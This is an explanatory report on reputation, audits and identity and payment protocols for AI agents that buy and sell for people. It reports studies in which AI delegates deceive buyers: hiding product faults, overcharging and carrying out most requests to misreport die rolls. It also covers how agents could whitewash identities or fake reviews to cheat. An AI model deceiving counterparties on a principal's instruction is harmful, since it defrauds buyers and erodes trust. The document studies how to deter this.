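If the fine is ten times the gain, the agency needs to check just over one claim in ten. Das and colleagues prove that raising penalties or making audits cheaper never leaves the agency or the public worse off. The proof relies on audits never finding an honest person guilty. If they sometimes do, larger fines have the same drawback as larger warrants.

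Wang and colleagues estimated how perfect inspection would affect the earnings of exploitative sellers. Instructions to exploit raised the tested agents' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. They rescored the sales as if every inspection had revealed missing or overstated goods and every buyer had refused them. Average earnings became $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit, so the gain from exploiting shrank from $13 to about 50 cents. Real inspections would miss some faults, and no inspection before payment would reveal an overcharge of 2%.

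To detect overcharging, an auditor could send its own agents to buy goods or request quotes. It can ask every seller for the same item, which removes much of the variation in honest prices. If that cut the standard deviation from 15% to 5%, about 39 quotes would detect the same overcharge as reliably as 350 ordinary sales. The seller's delegate must not recognise the auditor's agents, or it will quote them honest prices.

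An audit is much more likely to find an exploitative delegate when the marketplace uses statistics to choose the target. In the market of 10,000 delegates, a random audit finds an exploitative one 2% of the time, while an audit of a flagged delegate finds one 25% of the time. But a marketplace that audits only delegates with suspicious prices or many complaints will never discover exploitation that affects neither prices nor complaints. It also couldn't learn what share of misled buyers complain, a figure that Yang and colleagues had to assume and suggest estimating from audits. Some random audits are therefore worth paying for. On average, 300 of them would find only about six exploitative delegates, but the marketplace could then ask those delegates' customers whether they had noticed anything.

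## Whether reputation belongs to the model, the provider or the principal

Suppose an audit confirms that a seller's delegate knew about the faulty latch and hid it. The marketplace has to decide whose record to mark. The candidates are the model that wrote the misleading message, the provider that sold the service, the principal who gave the instructions, and the delegate's own identifier, such as an account name. A mark helps later buyers only if it predicts how the marked party will behave, and it deters cheating only if it takes business away from someone who could have prevented the harm. None of the four candidates meets both conditions well.

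### Marking the model

One model may run thousands of delegates, so evidence about it builds up fast. If 1,000 principals each make one sale a week, a marketplace collects the 350 deals it needs to detect a model-wide overcharge of 2% in two and a half days. One principal would take almost seven years to make 350 sales.

Now suppose that 30 of the 1,000 principals, or 3%, tell their delegates to exploit buyers. Those delegates hide a fault in 80% of their sales. The other delegates carelessly fail to mention a fault in 10% of theirs. After one sale each, buyers have about 121 complaints, 24 about the exploitative delegates and 97 about the others.

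If the marketplace records complaints against the model, all 1,000 principals share a complaint rate of 12.1%. Buyers who avoid the model because of that rate turn away 970 people who gave honest instructions, while those who accept it leave the other 30 unpunished. As with any shared reputation, one principal has little effect on the rate, and switching to exploitative instructions raises it by only 0.07 percentage points. A shared record can also hide small-scale cheating. If the 30 had instead added 2% to their prices, the model's average overcharge would be 0.06%, and the marketplace would need about 386,000 deals to detect it.

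If the marketplace marks principals, 121 people get a mark after one sale, and 97 of them gave honest instructions. After three sales each, though, only one honest principal has three marks, compared with about 15 exploitative ones. Real delegates would take longer to sort, because the gap in failure rates between careless and exploitative ones is smaller. At the failure rates in Wang and colleagues' simulated second-hand markets, a buyer who starts from the 3% figure needs to see about 35 of an exploitative seller's deals before exploitation becomes the more likely explanation, and an occasional seller will never make that many.

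The 97 careless omissions belong on the model's record because the model would make such omissions for any principal. When a seller uses that model, a buyer who knows the 10% rate can ask about faults directly or insist on an inspection.

This only works while the model stays the same. If an update cuts careless omissions from 10% to 2%, buyers who rely on the old record will trust the new version too little, and if an update makes the model worse, they will trust it too much. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes, and a separate identifier for a fine-tuned model, linked to the original's. Providers may not document every change. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's behaviour and risks.

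### Marking the provider

A provider outlasts its models and has a brand that buyers recognise, so a bad reputation does it a lot of harm. But its reputation depends on what thousands of customers do with its service. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) models this problem for firms, professions and whole countries. In the model, a group's reputation is the average past conduct of its members, and outsiders use it because they see only part of each member's own record. Members would have no reason to protect the group's reputation if outsiders saw nothing of individual conduct, and outsiders would not need it if they saw everything.

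Suppose that, of the sellers who use one provider, 10% are always honest, 10% always cheat and 80% do whatever pays. A buyer has a 70% chance of learning that a seller has ever cheated, and a tenth of the sellers leave and are replaced each period. A seller that always cheats then appears to have a clean record 37% of the time, because it is new or the buyer has not learned of its cheating.

If the 80% behave honestly, 96% of sellers with clean records are honest. Buyers therefore trust a clean record, and sellers who care enough about future sales will find it worth keeping. If the 80% cheat, only 23% of sellers with clean records are honest. With the bicycle's payoffs, trust is worthwhile only if the chance of honesty is at least one-third, so buyers refuse everyone and a clean record is worth nothing. The same people under the same rules can therefore end up in either situation.

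Tirole also shows how one bad episode can do lasting damage. Suppose that for a single period cheating is so profitable that all the opportunists do it. Their records are now tainted, so they have little reason to be honest later. New members look just like undetected old cheats, so buyers distrust them too, and they start cheating because honesty earns them nothing. A short crackdown doesn't end this. The distrust lasts only if turnover is slow, however. In the example above, buyers could trust clean records again one period after the shock. It also depends on buyers being unable to tell newcomers from old members, so a provider could weaken it by publishing each principal's joining date.

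When buyers can't see individual records, the group has to discipline its own members. A car buyer doesn't know who built the car, but the manufacturer can fire a careless worker. Tirole calls this delegated exclusion. A provider could similarly close the accounts of exploitative principals, and it can find them more easily than any buyer can, because on many services it can see both the instructions and the messages. But with the same error rates as the marketplace's price test, it would close about 73 of the 1,000 accounts, and two thirds of those would belong to honest people. It will probably do that only if its bad reputation costs it more than those customers are worth.

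A provider's average also mixes very different uses. Suppose its delegates place 980,000 grocery orders, of which 0.1% lead to complaints, and make 20,000 second-hand sales, of which 10% do. The overall complaint rate is 0.3%, which would mislead someone buying a used bicycle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work. That would solve the averaging problem, but each credential would rest on less evidence and so take longer to become reliable.

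### Marking the principal

The case for attaching reputation to principals is that delegates mostly do what people tell them to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard measure of cheating. People rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated this to a machine in one of three ways.

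| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same result. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get the machine to do it without telling it exactly how.

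In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so about as often with human agents as with machines. Human agents carried out 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. Both humans and models overwhelmingly followed requests for honesty. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often.

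These results support marking the principal, whose instructions largely decided whether the agent lied, but they also give a reason to mark the provider. The researchers assigned people at random to use the dial or report for themselves, so the dial users were no less honest to begin with, and only the interface differed. On a real service, the provider designs that interface. A provider that offers sellers a profit dial will have more customers who cheat than one that makes them write out each rule. The provider can also add its own prohibitions. In these experiments, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating most.

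Köbis and colleagues also report that when people could pick an agent after seeing its past die reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A public record that helps buyers avoid a dishonest delegate could therefore also lead sellers to choose it.

A principal's record would also be useful if people passed on their own habits to whatever delegate they used. For *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find the same car for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, a bonus that grew with their agent's share, and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

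The agents' results varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. If the agents were neutral tools, only the models' randomness should have caused variation. Personal characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who those people were. Embeddings, presumably numerical summaries of the instructions, explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

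In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each had a short chat with Claude, which then traded a book on their behalf. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding in *Project Deal* that asking for aggressive bargaining made no significant difference.

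The two sets of results may differ because of how detailed the instructions were. A few minutes of conversation about books leaves the model to do most of the bargaining, while a tested playbook for a $4,000 negotiation leaves it less to decide. If so, a principal's record would be most informative for firms that write detailed instructions, and the model's record for people who write a sentence or two. These experiments measured bargaining skill, though, and a skilled bargainer may be honest. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and a marketplace that flagged principals for one-sided deals would partly be flagging them for that skill.

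### Marking an identifier that can change hands

The marketplace could also attach reputation only to the delegate's own identifier. It would not need to know who runs the delegate or which model it uses, and the record could stay with the delegate if either changed. But the owner can sell the identifier. ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, issues each identifier as a token that the owner can transfer, and the ratings stay with the token.

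*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models the sale of company names. Each firm's only asset is a name that carries its track record, and customers can't see when a name changes owners. A market for names always develops, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only honest sellers bought them, customers would trust those names so completely that a bad sale would do no damage, and a cheat would gain as much from the name as an honest seller. An established eBay seller might get $6 more for a $75 bicycle. If a name kept that premium for 50 sales, it would be worth up to $300 to an honest seller or a cheat.

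Letting people sell names could also have a benefit. Someone about to leave the market normally has no reason to protect their record, but would if they could sell it. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name does rise after a success and fall after a failure. Filipovich (2000) tested whether this makes sellers more honest near the end of their careers, and found that in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

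Anyone can see a blockchain token move to a new owner, unlike the hidden sales in Tadelis's models. A marketplace could reset the record when a token changes hands, or at least flag the ratings that a previous owner earned. But an owner can avoid a visible transfer by handing over the account password or selling the company that holds the token. Chan and colleagues point out that owners could also lend identifiers, though the fear of getting one back with a ruined record may discourage them. An owner with no lasting tie to an identifier can also abandon it after cheating.

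### Records in layers

Since each candidate has a different weakness, a marketplace could keep all the records and let buyers combine them. Chan and colleagues propose a two-part identifier for this kind of use. One part is shared by every copy of a system, and the other is unique to an instance, which is roughly a single chat session. The identifier links to information such as safety certificates and past incidents. Incidents can be grouped by instance, user, dated model version or all versions of a model, or by a combination, such as every incident that involved hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4. In the bicycle example, the equivalent group would be every complaint about second-hand sales by one version of a model, which avoids most of the averaging in a provider's overall score.

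The identifier would also link an agent to any others it creates. In a hypothetical case from Chan and colleagues, a person tells an agent to run scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents with several providers. Each sub-agent's identifier leads back to the original agent, so the police can find the person behind it.

The links are easy to break, however. A user can copy an old conversation into a new session, and people who run a model on their own computers may have no provider to issue identifiers. Identifiers can also be stolen (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). Chan and colleagues therefore think investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the means to show that someone else was using it. They recommend only limited trials of identifiers, mostly where agents handle money or contact people, and would still let agents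 without identifiers use services.

Internet standards do not yet draw these distinctions cleanly. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of those standards, where participants discussed how existing login protocols have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the best reason to identify agents, but adds that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether it had permission.

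A more serious objection is that layers let each party blame another. The seller says that the delegate had the latch in its notes, the provider points to the seller's instruction to get a good price, and the session that sent the message has ended. Courts face the same difficulty. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes sorting cases by how the person and the agent worked together, distinguishing agents used purely as tools, agents that planned with their users, and agents that drifted off on their own.

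Dividing the blame equally among the model, provider, principal and identifier would weaken deterrence. Suppose a bad mark costs its recipient $20 in future business. A seller who receives the whole mark loses more than the $10 saved by hiding a faulty latch. If the marketplace splits the mark four ways, the seller loses only $5, so hiding the latch is profitable. Giving all four the full mark restores the deterrent, but it also punishes every other customer who uses the same model.

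A better rule might put the whole mark on the principal unless the logs show that the principal disclosed the fault to the delegate and told it to be honest, in which case the mark would move to the model's version. Sellers would then want to keep and release their logs. They also couldn't escape the mark by leaving the latch out of the delegate's notes, because they would have no log showing that they disclosed it. But someone selling one bicycle through an app may never have seen the logs and may not know how to get them. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, found that current approaches often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise their agents. It warns that users risk becoming "liability sponges". For consumer apps, it would be fairer to put the mark on the provider first, since it can read the logs, and let it pass the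 mark on to a seller who hid the fault.

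## What agent identity and payment protocols tell a counterpart

A marketplace can only keep a record of how a party behaves if it can identify that party, which depends on what a delegate sends with its messages and payments. Since 2025, card networks, software companies and blockchain developers have published competing rules for what delegates should send. Most of these rules address a shop's first concern, whether a real customer sent the delegate and will pay. Shops and buyers learn much less about how the delegate has treated other people.

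### Signed requests

Websites have usually recognised bots by network address or by the name each bot gives itself. But anyone can copy a name, and a rented network address reveals little about who is renting it. Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing, uses signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, in which a delegate signs each request with a secret key and attaches the web address where it publishes the matching public keys. The website fetches those keys and checks the signature.

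Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature does let a shop recognise an agent it has dealt with before, even after the agent changes its keys, because the agent's address stays the same. This is enough for direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity would require shops to tell one another how an agent behaved, and Meunier and Major's draft defines no way to do so. An agent can also abandon its address and set up another. The signing key belongs to the agent's provider, so a shop that blocks one address may turn away all of that provider's users.

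Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vets agents before approving them and gives each approved agent its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The merchant checks the agent's signature on each request, and further signatures help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lists three questions a merchant has to answer before a sale: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it is acting for a particular authenticated user, and whether that user told it to make this purchase. A merchant could answer all three and still not know whether the agent bluffs or files false complaints.

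Mastercard's Agent Pay is similar. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, explains that Mastercard lets only registered agents pay, and that its Verifiable Intent scheme should make every purchase traceable to the customer's explicit approval. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are building Web Bot Auth into their programmes.

### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles the customer's consent in the most detail. AP2's stated rationale is that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which is no longer true when a delegate pays.

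Suppose a cyclist wants a used folding bicycle for at most $80 and won't be watching when the delegate buys it. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The delegate drafts two "open mandates", one setting out what it may buy and the other what it may pay.
2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model, shows the mandates to the cyclist, who approves and signs them. Both contain the delegate's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both should expire as soon as practical.
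3. The delegate finds a bicycle for $75. The seller sends it a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The delegate signs two "closed mandates" for this particular purchase. They include a fingerprint of the seller's checkout, so neither side can quietly change the terms.
5. The delegate sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the cyclist's payment details. That company checks that the purchase is within the cyclist's limits and releases a payment credential.
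6. The delegate gives the credential and the checkout mandates to the seller. The seller checks them against its own checkout and the cyclist's conditions. Its payment processor then checks that the credential covers this sale and takes the money.
7. The seller and the payment processor each return a receipt.

If the cyclist is present, open mandates aren't needed, because the cyclist sees the final checkout and signs it directly. Whether or not the cyclist is present, ordinary code checks the mandates, so a cleverly worded message can't trick a language model into accepting a bad one.

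The seller learns that the order is genuine and that it meets the cyclist's conditions. The delegate may show each party only the conditions that party needs to check, so a spending limit in the payment mandate can stay hidden from the seller. Even if the seller saw the limit, it would already have signed a price by the time the mandates arrived.

The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not define how to settle one. The mandates show that the cyclist authorised the purchase if the cyclist later denies it, but if the latch breaks, they show only that the cyclist agreed to buy a folding bicycle for $75. The rules of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates through a checkout, give the purpose of the checkout mandate as protecting the business and that of the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

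### Finding an agent and paying it

In the open-source Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), agents advertise their skills on "agent cards", which help a delegate find another agent to hire. Each card is written by the advertised agent's owner. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) point out in *ERC-8004* that A2A assumes the two agents already trust each other.

The Agent Name Service adds information that an owner would have more trouble faking. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writes that it is meant to let businesses verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether the owner or the software has changed. Sine's employer, GoDaddy, contributed to the standard. Sine gives the example of a company that uses an agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges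 it to recommend the supplier's own products. The company sees no difference. A record of ownership would reveal the sale but not the nudge, so the company would still have to work out what the new owner wanted.

x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, does without any of this. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes the exchange. A server answers a request with the web's old code for "payment required", the agent signs a payment in a digital currency and asks again, and the server delivers. A payment can be as small as $0.001. An agent that receives worthless data for that price has lost a tenth of a cent and has little reason to complain, but a seller that does this to a million callers makes $1,000.

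### Ratings and escrow on a blockchain

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is the only one of these systems designed to carry a public history of conduct. It defines three registries that anyone can read. It is still a draft standard, but it has been running on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026, according to RNWY, a site that scores agents.

The identity registry issues a numbered, transferable token for each agent that links to a file with the agent's name, description and contact points. The reputation registry holds feedback. After a job, a client can post a score from 0 to 100 and can add tags and a link to details such as the task and proof of payment. The client can later withdraw the score, and anyone can attach a reply, such as evidence of a refund. The validation registry holds the results of independent checks, also scored from 0 to 100, by validators the agent's owner picks.

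Validation and client feedback both depend on the cooperation of the agent being judged. Only the agent's owner or operator can request validation, and a dishonest one has no reason to. Clients need the agent's signed permission to leave feedback. An agent should sign this when it accepts a task, but the standard sets no penalty for refusing. A buyer's delegate could protect itself by withholding payment until it has the signature.

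The live contracts now differ from this text, so the permission rule may have changed too. Quicknode (2026) documents a newer feedback function that accepts any positive or negative number instead of a score out of 100, so it can record many kinds of measurement. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests tags for star ratings, uptime, success rate, response time and revenue. An average across these would be meaningless, so readers have to filter by tag. Most of the tags are also weak evidence of honesty. A seller's delegate could be online 99.77% of the time and still hide every faulty latch, and one that overcharges would score higher on revenue.

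Some of the feedback isn't about an agent's conduct. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* (2026) lists an entry from January 30 that gives agent number 14,645 a score of 80. The comment praises how "they've standardized agent interactions" and mentions no job or payment. The registry numbers agents in order, so more than 14,000 must have registered by the day after the launch. That looks like bulk registration, and the count doesn't show how many of those agents had customers. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that the standard is really a registry of service endpoints (the addresses where software can be reached) and that the label "trustless agents" overstates what it does.

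ERC-8004 has no remedy for a cheated client. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposed an escrow system that could work alongside ERC-8004. The buyer locks the payment in a contract and names an evaluator, and the seller submits the work. Only the evaluator can then release the money or reject the work, and a rejection refunds the buyer.

Ethereum's *ERC-8183* allows the buyer to act as the evaluator, so a dishonest buyer could reject a good market report, get a refund and keep the report. Even an independent evaluator can harm the seller by doing nothing, because the buyer can reclaim the money once the deadline passes, even if the seller has delivered. CryptoSlate lists trust in evaluators and dispute handling among the problems that ERC-8183 leaves unsolved.

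Crapis and colleagues recommend recording each job's outcome in ERC-8004. A completed job would count in the seller's favour, while a rejected one would count against it or be neutral, depending on the reason and on who rejected it. This record is better evidence than a comment, at least if the buyer and seller were strangers, because real money was at risk. Extra code attached to a job can also check these records and automatically refuse to hire any agent whose score is below a threshold, although this check would be no more reliable than the scores.

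### The "Know Your Agent" framework and the standards bodies

On September 10, 2026, Ant International (2026), a payments company, announced that it had begun work with Mastercard and Visa on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks run. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Know Your Agent* (2026), they want to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, test the agent against common requirements for security and behaviour, and keep monitoring its transactions.

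The testing and monitoring could amount to a record of conduct, depending on what the companies look for. If they look only for stolen cards and unusual spending, a seller's delegate that hides faults will pass. Ant International's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, wants assessments to cover an agent's behaviour and task performance as well as its identity. The company already has a proprietary Agent Trust Rating that determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. A buyer would benefit from that rating only if Ant shared it or limited the agents that scored badly.

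Each network will also run its own checks and make its own decisions, so an agent that Visa rejects might still be able to pay through Mastercard. The networks would then share identities but not necessarily judgments about agents, and in the theory of indirect reciprocity, cooperation stays stable because judgments are shared. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, reports smaller trials of such controls under way in November at Visa, the payment firms BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit.

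Formal standards are at an early stage. The IETF's Web Bot Auth is a working draft that expires in March 2027 unless the group updates it. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a separate draft, describes a card on which a bot states its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has taken over work on AP2, according to FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 mandates. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing another specification, which an identity company donated in March (Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*).

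FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, set out three requirements for trustworthy agents in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He lists a verifiable identity, limits set by the person the agent acts for, and a way to trace each action to someone who can withdraw permission, but does not include a record of past conduct.

### What each system shows

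The table covers only what each system itself provides. Someone who pays by card, for example, also has the card's ordinary dispute process.

| System | Operator | Human's consent | Agent's configuration | Past conduct | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Web address only | No | No | No | No |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent approved by Visa | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Agent registered with Mastercard | Yes | No | No | No |
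| AP2 | Agent's key | Yes, with limits | No | No | Evidence only |
| A2A agent card | Self-described | No | Advertised skills | No | No |
| Agent Name Service | Yes | Partly | Match with registered version | Changes of owner or software | No |
| x402 | Payment address only | No | No | No | No |
| ERC-8004 | Owner's blockchain address | No | Optional, through a validator | Ratings | No |
| ERC-8183 | Blockchain addresses | No | No | Outcomes, if sent to ERC-8004 | Refund from escrow |
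| Know Your Agent (planned) | Yes | Unclear | Certification | Monitoring of transactions | None announced |

Among these systems, only ERC-8004 publishes ratings of an agent's past work, and ERC-8183 is a possible source of those ratings. Visa's, Mastercard's and Google's payment protocols carry the human's consent, so they fit the common description of these systems as proving authorisation rather than good conduct. Most of the others establish only some form of identity, and x402 shows little more than that someone has paid.

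The card networks can show that a customer approved a purchase, and ERC-8004 can show ratings of agents' behavior, but neither has the other's information. A counterpart that wanted both would probably have to work out for itself which ERC-8004 number, if any, belongs to an agent with a Visa key.

Proof of authorisation gives some protection against exploitation because it makes a deal harder for the principal to disown. But an exploitative delegate is usually doing what its principal authorised. A buyer's delegate that invents a rival offer to get a discount carries the same valid mandate as one that doesn't.

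### From a key to an accountable person

A counterpart can use a signature to find someone to complain about, or sue, only if somebody has checked who holds the key. Web Bot Auth gives a merchant a web address, and x402 and ERC-8004 give it a blockchain address. Visa and Mastercard know more because they decide which agents to admit. But Birch notes that registration with a card network does not give a merchant portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is or what they have authorised. If the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". Birch thinks the European Union's eIDAS rules for electronic identity and signatures could provide this proof.

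Agents that work inside a customer's own browser pose the opposite problem. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that a shop may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. Perplexity's Comet worked this way when it shopped at Amazon from customers' accounts. The shop knows which customer to hold responsible, but may not know that a delegate is involved, let alone which one. Knowing the customer is enough for a refund or a lawsuit, but it doesn't help build a shared record of how delegates behave, because the shop can file a complaint only under the customer's name.

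The payment companies seem content with this, since they want to hold people and firms responsible anyway. PayPal says that under AP2 the user, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable, not the agent.

### What protects a buyer from the seller's agent

Most of these checks protect merchants and payment companies, which have long dealt with stolen cards and false claims. They do less for a buyer facing an exploitative seller's agent. Birch argues that verification has to work in both directions, so a buyer's delegate should check that the merchant is a real business and that the bank account belongs to it. The Agent Name Service could help with this verification. These checks would stop an impostor but not a genuine bicycle seller who hides a faulty latch.

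AP2 gives the buyer a receipt and the seller's signature on the checkout. But most of the deception would happen in the conversation beforehand, which AP2 does not cover. If the seller's agent writes that the bicycle's latch is fine but the signed checkout lists just "folding bicycle, $75", the buyer's only evidence of the claim is its own chat log, which the seller can dispute.

Escrow gives the buyer more protection but costs more. The cyclist could lock the $75 under ERC-8183 and name a bicycle shop as the evaluator. Suppose the shop charges $10 for an inspection, which saves the buyer at most $30 when the seller has hidden the latch fault. Ignoring any deterrent effect, the inspection can pay for itself only if at least a third of sellers hide such faults. The escrow also wouldn't cover faults that appear later, because the contract closes once the evaluator releases the money.

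Loosemore advises organisations that receive agents to limit what any agent can do, whether or not it carries evidence of who sent it. The suggested measures are spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. A right to undo a purchase would also protect buyers from sellers' agents, especially if it lasted long enough for the buyer to try the product.

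An easier improvement might be to change what sellers sign. AP2 does not fix the contents of a checkout and lets developers define new conditions for mandates. A marketplace could add a field for the condition of each main part, and the cyclist could instruct the delegate to buy only where the seller has filled it in. A seller who hid the faulty latch would then have to sign a statement that it works. A bicycle shop's inspection within a day or two of delivery would be enough to show that the statement was false.

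## How agents can reset, fake or exploit a reputation

A buyer who proves that a seller lied about a product can put a complaint on the seller's record, but the seller can escape it by opening a new account under another name. This is called an identity reset or whitewashing. A seller can also open twenty accounts and have them praise one another, or spend years building a good reputation and then use it to cheat on its biggest deal.

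### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when players can get a new name for free. In each round, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After every round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them.

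If players can't change names, one rule is enough to keep nearly everyone cooperating: defect only against those who broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and meet the next partner with no record of the defection. Everyone could deter this by permanently ending cooperation as soon as anybody defects, but then one accidental defection would end all cooperation, and in a large group somebody defects by accident in almost every round.

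A convention that survives such mistakes makes newcomers pay dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the veteran defects some of the time and the newcomer cooperates anyway. A cheat who takes a new name has to pay the dues again, which cancels the gain from cheating. Honest newcomers also pay, because nobody can tell them from a cheat who has come back. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the total payoff is about 5% lower than under full cooperation. If a fifth leave, it is 11% lower, so dues reduce payoffs more in a market of short-lived delegates.

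Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one where veterans take something from newcomers. Veterans have to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again under a new identity. Letting veterans take from newcomers creates that gap with the least total loss, because the veterans gain part of what the newcomers lose. Restricting newcomers to small deals loses more overall, since nobody gains from the larger deals that don't happen.

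New sellers on eBay pay something like these dues, because established sellers get about $6 more for a $75 bicycle. Someone with only one bicycle to sell gets the lower price and never becomes an established seller.

### When a good name is worth more spent than kept

*Tempting the Agent* treats reputation like capital. A reputation consists of a score and the amount of evidence behind it, which together determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on every unit of business. A cheat takes a share *θ* of the volume once, then pays *κ* to return under a new name. Ignoring the cost of doing good work, an honest period yields *fv* and cheating yields *θv* − *κ*.

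With *θ* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 and *κ* = 10, the payoffs are:

| Volume of business | Cheating once | One honest period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 490 | 50 |

A little-known agent has no reason to cheat, because a new name would cost more than the agent could take by cheating. At a volume of 100, cheating yields eight times as much as an honest period. Cheating yields 0.45*v* − 10 more than an honest period at volume *v*, so the immediate gain from cheating grows as a better record brings the agent more volume.

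A marketplace could remove the immediate gain by requiring a stake. Suppose the stake is a share *s* of the volume and tying up capital costs 2% a period. Cheating and honesty pay the same when

(*θ* − *s*)*v* − *κ* = *fv* − 0.02*sv*, which gives *s* = (*θ* − *f* − *κ*/*v*)/0.98.

At a volume of 100, the stake has to be 0.35/0.98, or about 36% of the volume. Locking up 36 costs the agent about 0.7 a period, a seventh of its fee. At a volume of 1,000 the stake has to be about 45%, because the fixed cost of a new name matters less. In the model, honest agents also put less effort into their work as the stake rises, because it makes extra business less profitable. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

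An agent may not need a stake if it cares enough about future income. Suppose income in the next period is worth 95% as much to it as the same income now. A fee of 5 in every period is then worth 5/0.05 = 100 in total, compared with 40 from cheating. If next-period income is worth only 89% as much, the fees are worth about 45, so honesty is still slightly more profitable. But at a volume of 1,000, the fees are worth 455 and cheating yields 490. Such an agent would stay honest while it was small and start cheating once it became well known. In this example, a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest if the agent values next-period income at more than 90% of current income, and weakens it if the figure is lower. A delegate that rarely gets a customer, or whose principal will soon shut it down, is likely to be below 90%.

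These sums assume that an agent that cheats never recovers its business. Suppose instead that each period's income is worth 95% as much as the previous period's, and that a cheat can rebuild a volume of 100 in nine periods while earning nothing. Cheating every nine periods is then worth about 108, compared with 100 for permanent honesty. If rebuilding takes ten periods, honesty is worth slightly more. Anything that helps a new name look established sooner, such as fake reviews, can therefore make repeated cheating more profitable than honesty.

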